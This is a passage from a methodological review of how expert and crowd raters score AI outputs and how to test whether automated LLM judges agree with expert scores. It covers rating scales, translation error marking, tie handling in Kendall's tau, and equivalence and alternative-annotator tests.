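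Newer studies don't look much better. Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed 71 health-care studies published from 2023 to July 2025, and 22 of them relied on one or two evaluators. With one evaluator, a study can't measure agreement between raters. Five of the 71 didn't define what they were scoring. Among those that did, definitions of the same word could differ. "Usefulness" meant roughly relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, so two panels could each agree perfectly on their usefulness scores while measuring different qualities.

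## Experiments on scales, rubrics and the choice of raters

Studies of agreement usually differ in raters, material and scale at once, so comparing them can't show which of these affects agreement. An experiment can, if people score the same artefacts under two procedures that differ in only one respect. Few experiments meet this condition, and most of the useful ones come from machine translation, where the experts are professional translators. WMT, a yearly competition, has had people score competing translation systems since 2006, and its organisers have changed the scoring procedure several times.

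### The number of levels

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether automated judges match people better on some scales than on others. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items three times, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and six language models did the same. The researchers averaged the scores within each group and calculated the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the two averages:

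| Benchmark | What the raters judged | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
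| **All 150 items** | | **0.853** | **0.805** | **0.840** |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models match best on the 0-to-5 scale, but the table supports this only weakly. An intraclass correlation of 0.85 from 150 items has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89, so the 0-to-5 scale's lead of 0.013 over the 0-to-100 scale probably means little. The kind of task affects agreement far more than the scale does.

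The shortfall for 0 to 10 is larger, but it may come from a few people. The six men agreed less with each other on that scale (0.84) than on the other two (0.90 on both), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. Li and colleagues call 0 to 10 consistently the weakest choice, but when they varied how much randomness two of the models used, 0 to 100 did worst in three of the eight combinations of model and setting.

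The experiment tests the range of the numbers, not really the number of levels, because raters could give fractions such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale. The raters were also students who were not experts in the material.

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) compares a five-level scale with a yes-or-no question. Language models revised the rules on who may join a clinical trial, based on documents that explained what should change. GPT-4o then compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted, scored it from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent), and judged whether it was acceptable. Ten experts rated 160 cases, which produced 200 pairs of expert and automated ratings. Kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.69 on the five-level scale and 0.29 on the yes-or-no question.

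These two kappas are not directly comparable, because the 0.69 was calculated with quadratic weights and the 0.29 without weights. On a five-level scale, quadratic weights give 94% credit for scores one level apart. A yes-or-no question allows no partial credit, so two raters who differ slightly about a borderline case are counted as disagreeing completely. For example, the two radiologists' scores for 100 X-ray reports had a quadratic kappa of 0.71, but splitting the same scores into two groups lowers kappa to 0.59 or 0.60, wherever the split is made.

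That accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.40 drop in *RECITE*. Much of the rest may come from how the judge interpreted "acceptable". Of the revisions GPT-4o wrote, the judge scored 75% at 3 ("largely equivalent") or higher but accepted only 20%, close to the 25% that it scored 4. Experts who would accept a largely equivalent revision would then disagree with the judge on many cases, even if both saw the same flaws. The yes-or-no kappa is also very imprecise, at 0.29 ± 0.29, compared with 0.69 ± 0.10 for the 0-to-4 scale. Ro and Abbasi-Asl had good reason to use the 0-to-4 score as their main result, but the comparison doesn't show that more levels make raters more reliable. A hospital that needs a yes-or-no decision will have to define what counts as acceptable on either scale.

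### Experts and laypeople

*SummEval* (2020) introduced a collection of news summaries rated by both experts and crowd workers, and its results show that the more consistent panel isn't always the better one. The three experts had written conference papers or a thesis on summarisation. Both groups followed the same instructions and scored coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts, and the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero.

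The paper sides with the experts based on examples. In one, the experts marked down a summary with factual errors and unclear pronouns, but the crowd workers did not. In another, crowd workers penalised repeated phrases as factual errors, whereas the experts lowered the fluency score. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers selected them, so they can't show how often the experts were right.

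In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, and this time they could see each other's scores and discuss difficult cases. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The paper acknowledges that this could pull scores towards the first-round average. The 0.71 therefore measures agreement after the experts had conferred, and three new experts working alone would probably have an alpha closer to 0.41. The crowd workers never had a second round, so comparing their 0.49 with the experts' 0.71 is not fair either.

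Researchers can test raters better by planting errors in the text, because they then know the right answers. *LongEval* (2023) asked crowd workers to detect errors planted in summaries. The workers all had a special qualification and a good record, but they were right only 62% of the time and agreed little with each other (kappa 0.15). Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time and agreed much more (kappa 0.71).

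Whether machine translation has appeared to match human translation has depended on who rated it. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. The paper re-examined a claim, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers also supplied two thirds of WMT's 730,000 judgements in 2019, and that fewer than half of those came from workers who had passed quality control.

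### Marking errors in translations

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore translations from the 2020 competition. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25, so lower scores are better. Three translators marked every segment (roughly a sentence).

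The professionals' rankings were very different from WMT's. For English to German, WMT ranked a heavily reworded human translation last of ten, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, a human translation rose from ninth place in WMT's ranking to second in the professionals'.

Such a change could come from the raters or from the format. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6, which makes it possible to separate the two. The table, calculated from their published rankings, counts how many pairs of systems two procedures put in the same order:

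| Procedures compared | What changes | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT scores and professional error marking | Raters and format | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd and professionals, both on the 0-to-6 scale | Raters | 42 of 45 | 27 of 44 |
| Professionals on the 0-to-6 scale and professional error marking | Format | 44 of 45 | 44 of 44 |

Professional raters ranked the systems in nearly the same order whether or not they marked errors. Switching to crowd raters changed the order more, at least for Chinese to English, where the crowd ranked a machine above both human translations. For English to German, the crowd got the order nearly right, but its average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The WMT scores have further problems, since WMT rated different documents for different systems and averaged less than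 one rating per segment. For Chinese to English, its raters also compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese source.

Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking becomes necessary once systems are close in quality. They cite two systems that differed by only 0.04 on the 0-to-6 scale but by much more in error points. The scales have different units, so these raw gaps are not directly comparable. As a share of the spread between the best and worst machine systems, the gap was 29% on the 0-to-6 scale and 35% with error marking, a modest gain.

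Error marking makes more difference for individual segments, where the two professional formats correlated at only about 0.5. An evaluator therefore can't swap one for the other when each translation's score matters. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the agreement between pairs of MQM raters in the Freitag study as 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, well above the agreement for simpler formats. The raters still differed in severity, as the strictest translator's average penalty was 1.45 times the most lenient one's for German and 1.8 times for Chinese.

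Later competitions adopted parts of this approach. MQM marking by professional translators became the usual standard for testing automated metrics. To rank systems, WMT used a 0-to-100 score with described quality levels in 2022 and 2023, according to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025). It then switched to Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that WMT kept ESA in 2025. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned a version that shows several translations together.

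Even with a simpler format, the choice of raters remained a problem. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups rescore English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition. One group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used nearly the same ESA procedure as WMT. The other, 13 professional translators, used RATE, a more detailed format with five severity levels.

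| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Distinguishable groups among 8 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Advanced English speakers, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The new raters marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters did under nearly the same procedure. Popov and colleagues attribute this largely to better-qualified raters. But the new group also worked without time pressure, had extra examples in its guidelines, and saw eight translations at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much qualifications contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they never had the same people use both formats, because it would have cost too much.

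More marks don't necessarily mean more real errors. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, which suggests that WMT's raters missed many errors but marked few false ones. The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the advanced English speakers found, though both groups were careful, and there is no answer key for checking which of the remaining 35% were real errors.

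### Scores or comparisons

Averaging scores assumes that a point means the same thing to every rater. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who proved that rounding can reverse a comparison, also object to this assumption. Suppose ten raters score two systems from 0 to 100. One uses the whole scale and gives system X an 80 and system Y a 50. The other nine stay near the middle, and each scores Y 3 points higher than X. X's total is then 3 points higher than Y's, so X has the higher average even though nine of the ten raters prefer Y.

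Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread often helps but doesn't guarantee a fair result. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raters must agree on which possible outputs are best and worst, and on what score each should get. Translation comes close to this because evaluators can show raters a correct and an incorrect version, but stories have no single best version to show.

Asking raters which of two outputs they prefer avoids the problem of different scales, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't consider it safe either. No hospital should choose a system that writes slightly better X-ray reports in 90 of 100 cases and dangerous ones in the other 10, yet that system would win 90% of comparisons.

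Many evaluators also expect comparisons to be more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this with professional translators. The same three people judged each pair of translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply picking the better of two. The researchers turned every result into a preference or a tie and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

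| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Picking the better translation raised alpha by at most 0.02. The only sizeable gain, 0.13 for English to German, came from marking errors in two translations side by side. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of systems of similar quality. This is realistic when comparing a new version of a product with the old one, but comparisons may help more when the systems differ more in quality. Picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

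Seeing two translations together made the translators much more consistent about mistakes that both contained. For Chinese to English, they marked a shared error in both translations 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Translators who miss an error in one system's output but catch it in another's give the first system an unfair advantage, so showing the translations together helps even where overall agreement barely changes.

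Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, combined the side-by-side display with absolute scores. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each one from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. The sources were the same in each condition:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two translators | Gap when a translator rescores | Errors marked per segment |
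|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and the average gap between translators by 3 points. But the translators marked fewer errors than when they saw one at a time, and every system's average score went up. They may have stopped flagging trivial issues or read less carefully. The display also moved the human translation from fifth place to third, so scores from different displays shouldn't go into the same ranking.

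This format has a major advantage over a plain comparison because it keeps the absolute scores, which are needed to tell whether either artefact is good enough.

Plain comparisons also get harder to organise as the number of systems grows. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and Song and colleagues could evaluate only five pairs per language. A system compared mostly with strong ones will lose more often than its quality warrants, so analysts need a statistical model to correct for this. With absolute scores, they can take a simple average.

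### Instructions, worked examples and training

Better instructions have a small but measurable effect. In a smaller experiment, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation on the screen and changed only the guidance and the scale. The old ESA instructions described four points on a continuous scale, from "broken" at 0 to "perfect" at 100. The new ones allowed only steps of 5 and described five bands of quality, including how much editing a translation in each band would need. Translators also worked through a six-step tutorial with example errors.

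The average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, a reduction of about one sixth that chance would not easily explain. The translators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 11% longer. The gap between one translator's two scores for the same translation hardly changed (5.9 and 5.5). The paper also lists more stable rankings as a benefit, but its table shows no improvement (0.964 before and 0.962 after).

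Zouhar and colleagues changed the descriptions, the steps and the tutorial together, so their result can't show which of these changes helped. The translators preferred the described levels, rating them 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the old scale.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training raters or giving them a worked example for each level. Alpha rose by 0.30 in the experts' second round in SummEval, but that was because they revised their scores after seeing colleagues' answers, which is different from learning to apply a rubric. The psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies agreed poorly despite their calibration session, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether they would have agreed even less without it. Worked examples and practice rounds are sensible because they can reveal that two experts read a criterion differently, but they may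 not fix the problem, so evaluators should measure agreement again afterwards.

More detail in a rubric also has drawbacks. Popov and colleagues note that the core version of MQM has 36 subcategories, some of which overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", so two raters can agree about an error but label it differently. They cite median times of 49 seconds per segment for MQM and 34 for ESA, so the categories and other details make scoring roughly 45% slower. Professionals need that much detail to find out what to fix, but the Freitag experiment suggests that they don't need it to rank systems.

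What raters are told to judge can matter far more than how detailed the rubric is. Liu and colleagues, who had crowd workers check summaries for individual facts, also compared four ways of judging the same summaries. In some, people judged a summary against the original article, and in others they judged how well it matched a human-written reference. The results of the two approaches were almost uncorrelated.

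When raters scored summaries against the article, their ratings correlated strongly with how much people liked the summaries without having seen the article, and people tended to like longer summaries. So raters asked to judge whether a summary captured the important points may have been judging mostly how much it contained. A yes-or-no question about a specific fact leaves less room for such preferences, but it relies on the reference containing the right facts.

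### Blinding, order and spillover

Raters may score a text differently if they know that an AI wrote it. Freitag and colleagues therefore hid the source of every translation, human or machine, and showed each rater the systems in a different random order. None of the experiments in this section had experts score the same work both with and without knowing its author, so they don't measure how much blinding changes scores. Hiding the author is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

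Presentation order had a small effect in the one experiment that measured it. With up to four translations side by side, Zouhar and colleagues found very little difference in scores across screen positions. Neighbouring translations had a slightly larger effect. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100, and a similar neighbour lowered it by about 0.2 points on average.

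Half a point is small beside the 17-point gap between two translators, but averaging partly cancels out individual disagreements and leaves a constant bias in place. Half a point is also close to the 0.6 points that separated the two best systems in that experiment when translators saw three at a time. Choosing the neighbours at random spreads the effect across all the systems, so none gains an advantage. The experiment is less informative about order over time, such as whether the fiftieth report of the day gets a harsher score than the first, because the researchers shuffled the documents and let translators change earlier scores.

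According to *SummEval*, the crowd workers may have let their judgment of one dimension affect their scores on the others (a halo effect), because their pattern of disagreement was almost the same on all four dimensions, while the experts' pattern varied by dimension. This evidence is only suggestive, since good summaries may really be good in several ways at once.

Professional translators can score different dimensions independently to some extent. In the English-to-Russian study, Popov and colleagues had them score accuracy and fluency separately, and the two scores ranked 8 of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite orders. Two machine systems scored higher than the human translation on accuracy, but the human translation scored highest on fluency. Freitag and colleagues had found that human translations scored higher than the 2020 systems on both dimensions. A single overall score would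 not have shown that human translation had since lost its lead on accuracy but kept it on fluency.

Still, separate rankings don't rule out spillover, which could have made the accuracy and fluency scores more alike than they should be. Measuring it would require comparing the scores of experts who rated only accuracy or only fluency with those of experts who rated both. None of these experiments did that, so the size of the effect is unknown here too. An evaluator who worries about one critical dimension, such as whether an X-ray report is factually correct, can have a separate expert score it alone, though this requires an additional reading.

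## Testing whether automated scores agree with expert scores

A hospital that has expert scores for 100 X-ray reports can check an automated judge against them. It may want the judge for choosing between AI systems, for deciding which reports can go out unread, or for estimating how good a system's reports are on average. Each of these jobs calls for a different statistic:

| Decision | Suitable statistic | What it can hide |
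|---|---|---|
| Which system is better? | Rank correlation between the systems' average scores, or the share of pairs of systems that judge and experts put in the same order | Errors on individual reports |
| Can this report go out? | Agreement report by report, and both error rates at the cut-off | How serious each error is |
| What is the average score or pass rate? | Mean difference between judge and experts, with its confidence interval | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |

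In the legal data of Pradhan and colleagues, one version of the judge Prometheus 2 had a higher alpha than Llama 2 (0.43 against 0.32) but a lower rank correlation with the human scores (0.53 against 0.68). Prometheus 2 is the better choice if the actual score levels matter, while Llama 2 is better if only the order of the scores matters.

Overall agreement is too coarse a measure for decisions about single reports. Suppose the judge scores 100 reports and releases the 25 that it gives a 4. Radiologist A would have released 20 of these, plus 10 that the judge held back. They agree on 85 reports, but 5 of the 25 released reports (20%) needed work, and the judge held back 10 of the 30 good ones (33%) unnecessarily. The first error can harm a patient and the second wastes a few minutes, so the hospital needs to know both rates. Measuring them takes many reports. If A finds no fault in 30 released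 reports, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, and it takes about 300 faultless ones to show that the rate is below 1%.

### The limit set by expert error

When expert scores contain random error, even a perfect metric's correlation with them cannexceed the square root of their reliability. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.45, a metric that measured quality without error would correlate with them at √0.45 = 0.67. The mean of three such experts' scores has a reliability of 0.71, so the same metric would correlate with it at 0.84. Two papers that report correlations of 0.67 and 0.84 may therefore describe equally good metrics.

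Two of these experts correlate with each other at only 0.45 because both sets of scores contain error. A metric can correlate with an expert more strongly than that. If a metric correlates with one expert at 0.45, and that expert correlates with true quality at 0.67, then the metric also correlates with true quality at 0.45 / 0.67 = 0.67. It is about as noisy as one expert and has plenty of room to improve.

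The metric and a single expert also have to be compared against the same target, such as the mean score of three other experts. If pairs of experts correlate at 0.45, a metric as noisy as one expert would correlate at 0.57 with the mean of three experts. A paper could then report that its metric agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other, even though a fourth expert would also have reached 0.57.

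Noise in the metric further lowers the highest correlation it can reach with expert scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had automated judges score each response ten times, and at least one in five scores differed from the judge's most common score for that response. If a judge's reliability is 0.80, its highest possible correlation with one expert falls from 0.67 to √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.60.

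All of these limits assume that the errors are independent, both between experts and between experts and metric. A shared liking for long reports breaks this assumption. Suppose the experts' reliability of 0.45 consists of 0.30 from quality and 0.15 from length, and that length has nothing to do with quality:

| What the metric measures | Correlation with one expert | With the mean of three | With the mean of very many |
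|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Length only | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| The experts' own mixture of the two | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The metric that shares the experts' bias toward long reports correlates better with their scores than the one that measures only quality, and adding experts widens the gap. An evaluator can't detect this from the reliability figures, but can check for it by calculating the correlation between metric and expert scores among reports of similar length, or by planting errors in long reports and seeing whether the scores drop.

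### Whole systems and single artefacts

A metric can rank systems well even if its scores don't separate a system's good reports from its bad ones. Suppose that, in both the expert scores and the metric's scores, the averages of ten systems have a standard deviation of 0.3 levels, and the reports of any one system have a standard deviation of 1. The metric reflects the differences in quality between systems, perhaps through their style, but within each system its scores are unrelated to the expert scores. Across all individual reports, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.08. If the evaluator averages the scores of 100 reports per system, most of the variation within systems cancels out, and the correlation between the averages is 0.90.

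Conversely, a judge's scores can correlate highly with expert scores within every system while its ranking of the systems is wrong. The judge may sort each system's reports correctly but add half a level to every report from one system, for example because the judge and that system use the same language model.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to test translation metrics, distinguishes three ways to calculate an item-level correlation. An evaluator can pool all the scores, compare different systems' outputs for the same source text, or compare one system's outputs for different source texts. A hospital that uses a single system and wants to catch its bad reports needs the third correlation, which is zero in the example above.

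System-level correlations are also unstable because each system supplies only one data point. A correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.98 with ten systems, and 0.09 to 0.99 with five. A single very good or very bad system can also produce a high correlation. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to a noisy metric's scores, the Pearson correlation (the usual measure of a straight-line relation) rose to 0.99, while Kendall's tau, which uses only the order, was 0.82. Counting correctly ordered pairs of systems limits the influence of an outlier, but one terrible system among ten still makes 9 of the 45 pairs easy to order. A hospital choosing between two close competitors should check how often the metric orders close pairs correctly.

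### Tied scores

Kendall's tau compares how the metric and the experts order every pair of artefacts. It rises with each pair they order the same way and falls with each pair they order in opposite ways. A tied pair counts as neither, and ties are common on short scales. The 100 X-ray reports make 4,950 pairs, and radiologist A gave both reports the same score in 1,450 of them. In one set of English-to-German translations, Deutsch and colleagues found ties in 53% of pairs, mostly because the professional translators had marked no errors in either translation.

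Versions of tau differ in how they treat these pairs, and none of the existing ones that Deutsch and colleagues examined gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. They illustrate the problem with six translations, scored by number of errors:

| | Scores | Tau-b | Tau as WMT calculated it in most earlier years | Pairwise accuracy, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
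| **Metric 1** | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| **Metric 2** | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Metric 1 orders 14 of the 15 pairs correctly and swaps only the last two translations. Metric 2 gives different scores to four translations that the experts considered equal. Yet tau-b is about the same for both metrics, and Metric 2 gets a perfect score under the older WMT versions of tau.

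Ties also make it possible to artificially inflate a metric's correlation with expert scores. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined for that sentence, and evaluators leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a leading metric's scores into a few buckets. This removed many of the hard sentences from the average and raised the metric's apparent correlation by a wide margin.

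Their remedy is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs for which the metric gives the right order or correctly gives a tie. Metrics with decimal scores almost never produce ties, so a second step, tie calibration, treats score differences below a threshold as ties and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This is fairer than tau, but it favors metrics that make few distinctions. A metric that gave every translation the same score would be right on 53% of the English-to-German pairs. Evaluators should therefore also report how many pairs the metric orders correctly among those the experts did not tie.

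### Adding a model to the expert panel

A simple way to test whether a model can take an expert's place, which a correlation doesn't settle, is to add the model to the panel and check whether agreement falls. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) did this with 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts per paper and four language models answered the same questions about each paper's relevance, reliability and strength of evidence. The researchers measured how well the experts agreed with each other, then measured it again with each model included. Overall agreement fell significantly with either of two Gemini models but did not change significantly with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, which the researchers concluded were indistinguishable from the experts.

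This test understates how much a bad model disagrees with the experts, because it averages agreement over all pairs of raters. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so only half the pairs involve the model. If the experts match each other 70% of the time and the model matches them 50% of the time, average agreement falls only from 70% to 60%.

A model can raise agreement without judging well, because one that always picks the most popular answer will often match the experts. Both GPT-5 models raised agreement on the multiple-choice questions, which may mean that they judged well or that they tended to give the usual answer. A chance-corrected coefficient would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers had started with Krippendorff's alpha but dropped it because it was only 0.34 for the experts, even though at least two of the three agreed on 92%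 of the multiple-choice questions. Much of that 92% could be due to chance, since three people who choose at random between two options always produce at least one match, and with three options they do so 78% of the time.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

The conclusion that GPT-5 was indistinguishable from the experts has a more basic problem. A non-significant result means that a study could not rule out a difference of zero, but it may be equally unable to rule out a large one. Suppose a judge's scores average 0.05 levels above the experts' for the same reports, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the hospital decided beforehand that it could tolerate an average difference of 0.2 in either direction:

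| Reports | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −0.23 to 0.33 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | −0.04 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

In an equivalence test, the evaluator first sets the largest tolerable difference, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. If only a shortfall matters, the evaluator checks just the lower end of the interval, which is a non-inferiority test. Both tests are harder to pass with a small study, whereas a researcher who treats a non-significant difference as agreement is more likely to get that result with little data.

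The cancer study reports p-values of 1.0 for both GPT-5 models after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests to prevent false alarms. Going by the published test statistics, the uncorrected values were roughly 0.76 and 0.32. The correction is meant to make it harder to claim a difference, but it also makes it easier to claim that there is none, so the values of 1.0 are weaker evidence of equality than they appear.

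### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that has a tolerable shortfall built in. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 artefacts. With radiologists A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Leave out A. For each report, measure how close the judge's score is to B's and C's scores, and how close A's score is to them.
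2. Count the share of reports on which the judge is at least as close as A, and the share on which A is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained non-experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's reduced share.
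5. Repeat this with B and then C left out, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts that the judge beats. A judge with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes.

Suppose that on 100 reports the judge is strictly closer than A on 20, A is strictly closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge's share is 0.75 and A's is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's share must exceed 0.60, and it does so significantly (p = 0.01). If the result for B is the same, the judge wins against two of the three experts and passes. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge would fail on the same scores.

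The allowance largely determines the result in practice too. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and almost none passed with one below 0.05. They argue that experts justify a larger allowance because they cost more and are more reliable. But work that needs experts is often work where errors do serious harm, and a wrong radiology report is just as dangerous when radiologists are expensive. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes should influence the choice. A hospital should therefore set the allowance by the harm it can tolerate, before it sees the results.

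The test can pass a judge that makes rare but terrible errors, because it counts how often the judge is closer, not by how much. Suppose a judge agrees with B and C on 90 reports but gives a 4 to another ten that both consider unusable. If A differs from B and C only on 15 of the 90, by one level each time, the judge is closer on 15 reports and A on ten. The judge easily beats A, even though relying on its scores would send ten unusable reports to patients.

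Skewed scores also weaken the test. Experts gave a 5 for factual consistency in 89% of their ratings of the SummEval summaries. With simple instructions, the only model to pass on this dimension was Mistral, an older open model that also gave mostly 5s. Yet its scores for the collection as a whole had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores.

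The test treats the other experts' consensus as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority score or the average, depending on how closeness is measured. A judge that correctly spots a fracture all three radiologists missed will therefore lose on that report, though it would not have lost if it had missed the fracture too. A careless panel is also easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues recommend publishing the raters' agreement along with the result.

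### Replacing one expert score at a time

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each expert separately, so the same experts have to score all the artefacts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a successor by some of the same researchers, remove this requirement. Their procedure draws a random sample of artefacts, takes three human scores for each, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three scores with the model's and calculates alpha again. After several hundred repetitions, the model passes if alpha has reliably not fallen by more than a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement:

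margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human scores)

If the experts' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the model included must be reliably above 0.56. This is a genuine non-inferiority test, unlike the panel-addition study.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the correct answers. With 200 artefacts, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Labelling photographs is much more clear-cut than judging reports, though, so the photograph results are only weak evidence that the test works for expert scoring.

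Because the margin grows with disagreement, the test can pass a useless model when the experts barely agree. If a model scores at random, only one of the three pairs of scores still shows any agreement, so alpha falls by about two thirds. With an expert alpha of 0.05, the drop is 0.03, well inside the margin of 0.095. With an alpha of 0.20, the drop is 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08. In the simulations, random models began to pass once alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Their advice would exclude the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, for which alpha was negative.

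The test also favours the majority. When the simulated raters belonged to two camps with different standards, a model that followed the larger camp usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each camp separately if both matter. They also offer an equivalence version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. This version suits studies of how opinions vary, because a model that always gives the typical opinion would hide the variation. But a hospital that wants correct reports has no reason to reject a model for being more consistent than the radiologists.

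### Separating artefacts by expert certainty

An overall coefficient can make a judge look as good as the experts because it mixes clear cases with contested ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, therefore sort artefacts by how far the human raters agreed and compare the scores within each group. One of their datasets contains pairs of sentences that five people labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other. They compared the people's alpha with the alpha between the majority label and the most common answer of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet:

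| Share of raters who chose the most common label | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 80% up to 100% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Below 80% | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model appears to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other, but this advantage comes entirely from contested cases. On clear cases, where errors are hardest to excuse, it agrees with people less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in the SummEval experts' scores.

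Items that people disagree on can make any scorer look better than it is. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a third answer has to match one of them, even if it comes from a coin toss. In simulations, a random labeller seemed to perform reasonably well when many items were contested, but its poor performance was obvious when most were clear.

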